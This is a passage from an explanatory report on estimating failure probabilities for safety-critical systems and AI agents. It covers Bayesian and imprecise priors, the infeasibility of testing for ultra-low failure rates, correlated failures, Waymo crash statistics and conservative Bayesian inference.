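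The models made largely the same mistakes, with error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and an analyst who treated the answers as independent expert opinions would become overconfident. The models' uncertainty ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. Compared with the best conventional prior, the models' guesses clearly improved predictions on one of four benchmarks, helped marginally on two and increased the average error on the fourth. On 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four.

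The audit did not study priors on failure probabilities, so these figures are not error rates for them. Still, the shared errors suggest that a company polling several models about its agent may not be getting separate opinions. Zou and Liu limited the damage from bad guesses by letting the data determine how much weight those guesses received. That method would backfire after a test with no failures. Under a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability of 3,000 runs without a failure is b/(b + 3,000), which rises with b, so the data would always favour the most optimistic of these priors.

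### When the prior and the data conflict

Prior-data conflict occurs when the results are very surprising under the prior. Suppose the company starts with Beta(1, 9999) and the agent fails five times in 3,000 runs, a rate of 0.167%. Under this prior, the probability of five or more failures was only about 1 in 1,500. The posterior mean is 0.046% and the 95% upper bound is 0.081%, so the company would be claiming with 95% probability that the agent's true failure rate is less than half the rate observed in the test.

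Walter and Coolen trace this problem to the weighted average, which blends the prior and the data however far apart they are. The posterior can therefore look precise when the assessor should be unsure whether the prior or the data is wrong. A company that saw five failures should first ask why its prior was so far off, and perhaps discard it.

A clean test can show that a prior is too pessimistic, but not that it is too optimistic. Under the uniform prior, the chance of 3,000 clean runs was only 1 in 3,001, so the company's result strongly conflicts with that prior. The same result had a 77% chance under Beta(1, 9999), and would have had a 99.7% chance under a prior based on a million imaginary clean runs. Yet over-optimistic priors are the ones that could lead a company to release a dangerous agent.

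The usual precaution is sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with several priors and reporting how the answer changes. The table above is a small example. Zhao and colleagues add that assessors should decide which priors are unreasonable before they see the test results. Otherwise, assessors could choose the answer by dropping a prior that led to an embarrassing bound.

### Reporting a range of posteriors

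In imprecise probability, the assessor starts with a set of priors, updates each one with the same data, and reports the range of posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set of priors to a committee whose members hold different opinions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the method with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. With a single prior of Beta(2, 2) for the probability of heads, the posterior is Beta(5, 9), with a mean of 5/14, or 0.36. Now suppose the assessor accepts any Beta(α, β) with both parameters between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is

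(3 + α)/(10 + α + β).

It is lowest when α = 1 and β = 3, which gives 4/14, or 0.29, and highest when α = 3 and β = 1, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which does not match its set of priors. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range would shrink to between 0.300 and 0.302, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

A well-chosen set of priors also produces a wider range of posterior means when the data conflict with the priors. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, consider priors with a mean success rate between 40% and 70% and a strength of between one and five imaginary trials. If three of six trials succeed, which is consistent with the priors, the posterior mean lies between 0.45 and 0.59. If all six succeed, it lies between 0.73 and 0.96. The range widens because the priors vary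 in strength. If they all had the same strength, it would be equally wide however many of the six trials succeeded.

For the agent, the company could accept every prior Beta(1, b) with b between 1 and 9,999. The 95% bound would then range from 0.023% to 0.100%, and a cautious reader would use 0.100%. Assessors of safety-critical systems often report only the least favourable result from such a set of priors.

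The set must still exclude some priors. If it contained every possible prior, some would be so strong that 3,000 runs could not move them, and the range would be as wide after the test as before it. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, uses it to argue against the view that evidence alone can determine the set. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids it. That helps an assessor who is willing to exclude some priors, but the assessor must justify the exclusions just as they would a single prior.

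### The dispute over subjective priors

Opponents of subjective priors in safety claims worry about who chooses them, because a company that wants approval for its agent has a reason to be optimistic, and a test with no failures will not expose that optimism. The Safety and Reliability Society warns in its guidance that an overconfident prior can inflate the predicted chance of success, and compares this to lawyers who supply inaccurate prior information to "deduce" the outcome they want. Others object that the method is impractical because few assessors can state a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues accept that difficulty but still consider Bayesian methods the most appropriate for critical systems. They ask assessors for a few beliefs they can defend instead of a full distribution.

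Defenders of priors answer that classical methods involve similar judgements but leave them unstated. As section two showed, the classical bound for a clean test is also a credible bound under a very pessimistic prior. A regulator who reads "95% confidence" as a 95% probability has in effect adopted that prior without discussing it. Choosing a default prior still requires judgement, as the table shows. Winkler and colleagues argue that assessors should be "candid" about everything they know and not try to be conservative in their inputs.

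A classical confidence bound does not assume a prior, even when it gives the same number as a Bayesian bound. But its guarantee concerns how often the procedure errs over repeated use, while the regulator has to decide about one agent. Knowledge of the agent's design and history will affect that decision, perhaps through the confidence level the regulator demands or the number of tests it requires. Stating a prior at least lets other people see how much weight that knowledge received.

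The objection about motives still stands, and the best response is to report the real and imaginary runs separately. If the company publishes its 3,000 clean runs alongside its Beta(1, 9999) prior, a regulator who distrusts the imaginary runs can remove them and recover the 0.1% bound. The regulator could not tell from the 0.023% bound alone that most of the evidence came from the prior.

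## Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Without a strong prior, the company's 3,000 clean runs support an upper bound of about one failure in 1,000 runs. Some safety-critical systems have far stricter targets. The most often quoted target, for civil airliners, is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a target a thousand times stricter than that. In 1993 they argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that complex software meets such targets.

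### From hours of testing to hours of use

Their argument concerns systems that run continuously, so they measure testing in hours instead of runs. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The time to the next failure then has an exponential distribution, and the chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt).

The assessor expresses prior belief about λ as a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a − 1)e^(−bλ). This does for a rate what the Beta distribution does for a probability, with a acting roughly as a number of imaginary failures and b as a number of imaginary hours. If the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the likelihood is e^(−λt₀). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, in which b has become b + t₀. Averaging e^(−λt) over this posterior gives the chance of surviving a further t hours:

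R(t) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a.

An assessor with no prior opinion might try to make a and b vanishingly small. After a test with no failures, however, the resulting posterior is improper, as it was for the log-uniform prior in section three. Littlewood and Strigini therefore use a prior that is flat in λ, which is the case a = 1 and b = 0:

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, just as the agent had an even chance of another 3,000 clean runs. To support a median time to failure of a billion hours, the assessor would need to observe a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

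Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor who has real grounds for confidence. The requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. Under the flat prior, the chance of surviving another million hours would be about 1 in 1,000. For even odds, the assessor needs values of a and b that satisfy

1/2 = [(b + 10³)/(b + 10³ + 10⁶)]^a.

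One solution is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test, an assessor with this prior already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. Another solution is a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, for which the prior chance was 49.9%. The assessor ends up believing the system will survive a million hours only because they nearly believed it at the start.

The same limit follows from the definition of conditional probability, whatever the shape of the prior. If S(t) is the prior probability of surviving t hours, the probability of surviving t more hours after a failure-free test of t₀ hours is S(t₀ + t)/S(t₀). Passing the test therefore only divides the prior probability of surviving all t₀ + t hours by the prior probability of passing. If the assessor gave the system a 90% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability of long survival by one ninth of its prior value. An assessor who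 gave it a 50% chance would learn more from a pass, but would still need a prior probability of long survival of about 25% to finish at 50%.

After 3,000 clean runs, the agent has at least an even chance of completing the next million without failure only if the prior made 1,003,000 clean runs in a row at least half as probable as 3,000. The uniform prior is far from meeting that condition.

### Why anyone needs one failure in a billion

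The airliner target of one failure per billion hours looks less extreme when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime, which implies about 100 million flying hours. If one system on each aircraft fails at the target rate, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure somewhere in the fleet is about 10%. An aircraft has many such systems, and with ten the chance would exceed 60%. Showing by testing, at 95% confidence, that one system meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure, which is 30 times the fleet's lifetime flying hours.

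A widely used language model has a similarly large number of chances to fail. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a billion, it would fail about once a day. If its developer will accept at most a 10% chance of a particular serious failure happening even once in a year, the probability of that failure must be below about 3 in 10 trillion per query. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 10 trillion test answers without a failure, which is about 28 years of the model's traffic.

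In three days of use, the service would produce three billion answers, enough to support a failure rate bound of one in a billion if none of them was a failure. But users would bear the risk during that test, and someone would have to recognise any failure. A reviewer who spent one minute on each answer would need about 5,700 years to check them all.

Some products are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of Bell's telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew the switches were this reliable from operating very many of them, evidence they could not have had before the switches entered service.

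### Testing many copies

Running several copies of a system at once shortens the test. Butler and Finelli calculated by how much in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. They consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They add that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

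Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second in use needs about 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. They doubt that many systems qualify, because a system with more time between inputs usually does more work on each input.

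Agents have the same problem. If each run takes ten minutes, three billion runs would take 57,000 years on one copy of an agent, or nearly six years on 10,000 copies running in parallel. All of those runs would have to finish before the developer changed the model.

### Why redundant versions fail together

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by duplicating them. Applied to software, the idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to let a majority vote decide the output. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is

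3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a million, which a few million tests without a failure could support, the result is about 3 in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the three versions do not fail independently, the system's hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

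Versions from separate teams tend to fail together because, as with the safety channels in section three, some inputs are hard for all of them. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version written by a typical team fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

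Multiplying two agents' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if their failures are independent. Suppose each agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and all their failures fall on the hardest 1% of tasks, where each fails 10% of the time. Even if they fail independently within those hard tasks, both fail on 1 task in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. If they also learned from much of the same text, they may make the same mistakes on the hard tasks, which would make joint failures even more common.

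Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence predicted that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report a later analysis of the same data in which Hatton found that voting among three versions still reduced failures by a factor of five to nine compared with a typical single version. That gain is useful, but far too small to reduce a failure rate of one in a million to a few in a trillion.

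Testing whether versions fail independently runs into the same difficulty as testing the whole system, because the joint failure rate must be about as low as the system's target failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider a hypothetical case in which versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

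### A good development record

A developer might instead argue that its methods have always produced systems that met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial with an unknown chance of success. With a uniform prior, the rule of succession applies again, so after n successes in n projects, the next project has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. That chance is 92% after ten successes, and reaching 99.9% would require 998 successful projects in a row.

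Adding a clean test to this record raises confidence only a little. Suppose the company's ten earlier agents all met the target of less than one failure in a million runs, so the new agent has a 92% chance of meeting it too. Suppose also that an agent that misses the target fails once in 10,000 runs. If the new agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, its chance of meeting the target rises to about 94%, because an agent that misses the target would also pass this test 74% of the time.

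Even this calculation is optimistic. Like any calculation that takes its prior from other systems, it assumes that the new system is similar to them, and engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity between software projects. It also assumes that the company knows its earlier agents met the target. If the target is an extremely low failure rate, the company could know that only after those agents had been used an enormous amount.

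### What self-driving cars have shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found that a uniform prior changes the answer by one mile, although a prior that reflects real safety evidence could change it a great deal.

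Even a car ten times as safe as a human driver would have only a 74% chance of completing those miles without a death.

This mileage is now achievable. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, the total was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, its cars would have passed 275 million in early July.

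Reaching that distance does not show that Waymo's cars match humans on deaths, because RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. Police told CBS News that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo didn't start that crash, but human crash statistics normally count every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault. Allowing for one death in a test plan would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and allowing for two would raise it to about 580 million.

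RAND's human death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It covers the whole country and every type of road, while Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets in five urban areas. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found from regulatory data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars have no occupants who could die in a crash, which lowers deaths per mile even if the cars drive no better. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. It also pools miles from all its software releases. A single release would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles at the pace of spring 2026.

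Serious injuries are common enough to support a much firmer conclusion. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be as high as about 15% of the human rate, but not equal to it.

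The figures for individual cities are less certain. In three of the five areas, Waymo had no such crashes and reports a 100% reduction. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's mileage and its estimates of the human rate.

| Area | Miles driven | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 30% of the human rate |
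| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 84% of the human rate |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 158% of the human rate |

The headline figure is the same for Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the Los Angeles data support a large reduction, while the Atlanta data do not rule out a higher rate than human drivers have.

The evidence is stronger still for less severe injuries. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles (Kusano et al., 2025) compared 11 types of crash with human benchmarks. According to Waymo's summary of the results, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and intersection crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent. By June 2026, Waymo's rate for all crashes with a reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

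*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Self-driving companies had to report even tiny bumps that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each incident. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

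Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in those years. At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect about half a death on average in 50 million miles, so even cars no safer than human drivers would more likely than not have had no fatal crashes.

These comparisons measure average crash rates on the roads where Waymo has driven. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that a lower overall crash rate can still come with a transfer of risk from one group to another, or with negligent driving in particular situations.

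### Replies to the argument

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never proposed a numerical limit on what engineers can claim, although many people have read the 1993 papers that way and often credit them with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini meant to show how much evidence each claim needs, so that readers could judge whether they could gather it. The practical limit depends on the system and changes with technology. For example, the distance that RAND calculated in 2016 came to equal roughly 16 months of Waymo's driving.

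Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers make far longer simulated tests possible, but they point out that doubts about the simulator and the grader then limit what the tests can show more than the number of runs does. To study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen, Waymo simulated past ones between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about the kinds of crashes humans cause, but much weaker evidence about any new kind that only a computer would cause, because the reconstructions contain none.

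Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software. They argue that a program doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design faults that produce the same result whenever the same conditions recur. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th use, which would pass 65,535 tests and then fail the next. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before failing. Running a million copies for an hour each might reveal neither fault. The aviation software standard DO-178C similarly does not let engineers assign failure rates to software as they do to hardware. The industrial standard IEC 61508, however, recommends statistical testing.

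These examples are a serious warning about how engineers choose their tests, but they do not show that probability is the wrong tool. A consecutive stretch of hours is not a random sample of dates. If the engineer drew 3,000 test dates at random from the four-year cycle, the leap-year fault would have an 87% chance of appearing. The counter is a harder case, because the fault depends on earlier runs. An agent that keeps notes or files between tasks could have a similar fault, and no number of test runs would reveal it if each started from a clean state. The claim that software always fails in the same way is also less true of language models, because they usually sample their replies.

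Littlewood and Strigini respond that uncertainty about future failures remains whether or not anyone quantifies it. The critics want better engineering practices instead of statistics, while defenders of the aviation standard think current practices are good enough. Settling that dispute requires finding out which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequencies.

A more practical response is to avoid needing such reliable software. Under 1993 guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant with a stricter target needed separate protection. A company could apply the same idea to the database agent in section one. Suppose it will accept a one-in-a-billion chance per run of losing customer records for good, and its backups fail to restore deleted records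 once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the agent can delete records by mistake as often as once in a million runs. Showing that would still take three million clean runs, a thousand times fewer than without counting on the backups. This reduction disappears if the agent can also delete the backups.

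## Bounds that hold under the least favourable prior

An assessor who wants to claim more than testing can show has to put other evidence into the prior, but few assessors can defend a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as being 90% sure that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The result is the weakest conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. This is a form of the imprecise probability described in section three, with a much larger set of priors.

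### One belief and its worst case

Suppose that before testing, the company is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000 and can say nothing more about p. It wants to know how sure it can be, after 3,000 clean runs, that p is at most 1 in 1,000. Let θ = 0.9 be the prior confidence, ε = 1/10,000, and b = 1/1,000.

Under any prior, the posterior confidence that p is at most b equals A/(A + B). Here A is the probability that p is at most b and the agent passes the test, and B is the probability that p is above b and the agent passes. An agent passes n runs with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The least favourable prior makes A as small and B as large as possible.

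The company's belief places a probability of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. This adds least to A if all of it sits at ε, where an agent is least likely to pass. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above b. There it adds most to B if it sits as close to b as possible, because an agent that only just misses the target has the best chance of passing. A test would expose an agent that failed half its tasks within a few runs. The worst prior therefore has just two points, one at ε and one just above b, and the confidence that p is at most b is at least

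θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues prove this in the road-testing paper discussed in section four. In the company's case, an agent at ε passes with probability 74.1% and an agent at b with probability 5.0%, so a clean test multiplies the odds that the agent is at ε rather than b by 14.9.

| Prior confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean runs | 95% bound on p after 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
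|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% | 0.035% | 830 |
| 50% | 93.7% | 0.108% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 0.181% | 5,710 |

The company needs a prior confidence of about 56% that p is at most 1 in 10,000 to match the 95% that the uniform prior gives. The uniform prior gives only a 0.01% probability that p is that low. It reaches 95% because it puts nearly all its weight on agents so bad that 3,000 runs would almost certainly expose them. The worst-case prior moves that weight to just above 1 in 1,000, where the test is least able to reduce it. An assessor who kept only the 0.01% belief and assumed nothing about how the remaining probability is spread would finish with a confidence of 0.15%.

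### Treating a cautious claim as true

The method grew out of a dispute in the early 1990s over the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After reviewing the wider plant, which also had a simpler hardware shutdown system, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that people seemed at one stage to reason that, because they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they would claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as the true value.

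Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that p is at most y, and the system might fail every time if that belief is wrong, the chance that the next demand fails could be as high as

x + y − xy.

To treat the probability of failure as 1 in 1,000 before any testing, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The company is only 90% sure, so based on what it has stated, its agent's next run could have a 10% chance of failing.

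Even a short clean test rules out an agent that always fails. After 3,000 clean runs, the worst-case chance that the next run fails drops from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 8,800. The worst prior again has two points, but the second is now at a failure probability of about 1 in 2,200. An agent with a higher failure probability would fail more often in future, but would be less likely to have passed the test.

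That second point was just above 1 in 1,000 when the question was whether p is below 1 in 1,000, so no single prior is the worst for every question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that using the worst prior from a different question gives optimistic answers. If the company used the points 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,200 to check its bound of 1 in 1,000, it would conclude that p was certain to be below the bound, because both points are.

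Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) apply the same arithmetic to a new aircraft in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The chance of a catastrophe on the next flight could then be about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt. Proving a smaller failure rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change the result, so effort is better spent on reducing the doubt or limiting how bad the system can be if the claim is wrong.

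### When more testing does not help

If the company wants more confidence in its original figure of 1 in 10,000, b equals ε and the formula reduces to θ. The two points of the worst prior then lie side by side, so agents at either point pass equally often, and the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many clean runs the company adds. For any bound below 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence is zero. Bounds slightly above 1 in 10,000 are possible but require many clean runs. For 95% confidence in 1.1 in 10,000, the company would need about 74,700, compared with 27,200 for the classical bound.

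This limit is partly justified, because no feasible test can distinguish an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs from one that fails very slightly more often, and the company has given no reason to expect anything better than 1 in 10,000. But the result becomes absurd in a long test. After a million clean runs, the classical 95% bound would be about 3 in a million, while CBI would still report 90% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000. An agent with that failure rate has less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of completing a million runs without failing. The worst prior produces this result only because it assigns no probability to any lower failure rate, which is the belief inertia described in section three.

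Bishop and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2011. They thought real experts would not hold such a prior, and would come to believe in ever lower failure rates after a long enough clean record. One remedy is to add a second belief. Suppose the company is also 50% sure that p is at most 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 clean runs, its worst-case confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 rises only from 90% to 91%, but after 30,000 it reaches 98.7%. But experts are poor at judging probabilities this far into the tail of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues expected them to be more comfortable with the belief that the system might have no faults.

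### A chance that the system never fails

Let P be the prior probability that p is exactly zero, and leave the rest of the prior unknown. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure probability q. After n clean runs, the chance of m more is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

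If q is very high, the clean test has already ruled it out, and if q is very low, the future runs are safe anyway. The worst value lies in between. For as many runs again as the test contained, m = n, and we can write s for (1 − q)^n. With P at 50%, the expression becomes

(1 + s²)/(1 + s),

which is smallest when s = √2 − 1. Its value there is 2(√2 − 1), or 0.83. For the agent, this corresponds to a q of about 1 in 3,400. So if the company gives its agent an even chance of never failing, 3,000 clean runs guarantee at least an 83% chance of another 3,000, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. For other values of P the minimum is 2√P/(1 + √P), and a prior chance of only 11% is enough to guarantee the even odds that the uniform prior gives.

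| Prior chance that the agent never fails | Next 3,000 runs all succeed | Next 10,000 | Next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 48% | at least 25% | at least 10% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 69% | at least 51% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 95% | at least 90% |
| Uniform prior, for comparison | 50% | 23% | 0.3% |

The last column depends almost entirely on the prior. A company that starts with a 50% belief in perfection ends with a 51% worst-case chance of a million runs without failure, so the test has added about one percentage point. The test adds much more over shorter periods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* to explain why a manageable amount of testing can support a long period of service. If assessors are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and it runs for n hours without a critical failure, the worst-case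 chance that it will run for another 10n hours without one is about 96%.

Filling in the unknown part of the prior with a distribution that looks cautious can make predictions far too optimistic. With the half-perfect, half-uniform prior from section three, the chance of another 3,000 clean runs is 99.98%, compared with 83% under the least favourable prior. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of the half-uniform prior deceptive.

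*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies the result to the gradual release of self-driving vehicles. If there is a 90% prior chance that the vehicles have no safety-relevant faults, any amount of accident-free driving gives at least a 94% chance that the next five times as much driving will also be accident-free. For a fleet of constant size, two months without an accident would give this confidence for the next ten months. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet does that much driving sooner, so a year without an accident gives the same confidence for only about another year and a half. The period would also be shorter for an AI agent with a growing customer base.

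A single failure disproves perfection and reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage. When a product fails that people thought was almost immune to design faults, engineers normally take it out of service, look for the fault, and build a new argument for the repaired version. This response is sensible for a reactor's shutdown system, but much less useful for a product whose users can tolerate an occasional failure.

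### Whether a language model could be fault-free

In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) argue that perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny failure rate. Anyone who claims an extremely small rate seems to accept that the system has faults, and people must then trust a very precise judgement about how rarely those faults cause failures. A claim of perfection needs only evidence that the design is so simple that the developers may have got it completely right.

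That argument cannot be made for a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they say engineers consider infeasible for AI. Random sampling is also an obstacle, because a model that samples its replies usually gives some probability to an enormous number of them, including bad ones. For many kinds of failure, p may therefore be tiny but is not zero.

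Bishop and colleagues also doubt that the control functions of self-driving cars could be perfect, but they think perfection is more plausible for a separate safety monitor, such as a simple program that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle. It is most plausible in a mine or a factory, where the hazards are well understood. A monitor for city traffic would have to recognise far more complicated dangers without making the car too slow to be useful.

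For the database agent in section one, the equivalent is a permission system, a small program that prevents the agent from deleting customer records. The company could reasonably give a high probability to this program being correct. If it is, the probability that the agent deletes customer records is zero, even if it tries every day. The company can't make a similar argument about wrong answers to customers' questions, because no simple program can recognise them all.

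If the company can't believe that the agent is perfect, Bishop and colleagues suggest assuming instead that its failure probability is too low to matter over the period in question. Suppose the company gives a 50% chance to p being at most one in a million. The guaranteed chance of completing the next 3,000 runs without a failure is still 83%. For the next million runs, it falls from the 51% obtained by assuming possible perfection to 19%, because an agent that averages one failure per million runs has only a 37% chance of completing a million without one. To recover the 51%, the company would have to believe in a rate of about one in a billion. Belief in a very low failure rate can therefore replace belief in perfection for a short pilot, but over millions of runs the rate must be so low that believing in it is about as hard to justify as believing in perfection.

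### Self-driving cars and rare failures

Zhao and colleagues first applied CBI to self-driving cars in 2019, as an alternative to the calculation that led RAND to require 275 million miles without a death. If an assessor is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, the requirement under the worst-case prior is only 69 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would drive that distance in about four months, compared with 16 months for 275 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

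An assessor who started with a uniform prior would need about 21 billion miles without a death to become 90% sure that a car was 100 times as safe as a human driver. The figure of 69 million miles is lower because it assumes 90% prior confidence, so it is only as convincing as the evidence for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety systems that work independently of the car's machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but they also say that finding support for beliefs this strong remains an unsolved problem.

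Earlier CBI methods covered only tests without failures, because any failure of a reactor's protection system is unacceptable. Self-driving cars will eventually have fatal crashes even if they are very safe, so Zhao and colleagues extended the method to allow for them. With k failures in n miles, the likelihood of the result is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n − k), which is close to zero for an extremely safe car as well as for a dangerous one. The worst prior can therefore put the favourable probability at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, rather than at ε, which makes a fatal crash strong evidence that the car is less safe than the assessor had hoped.

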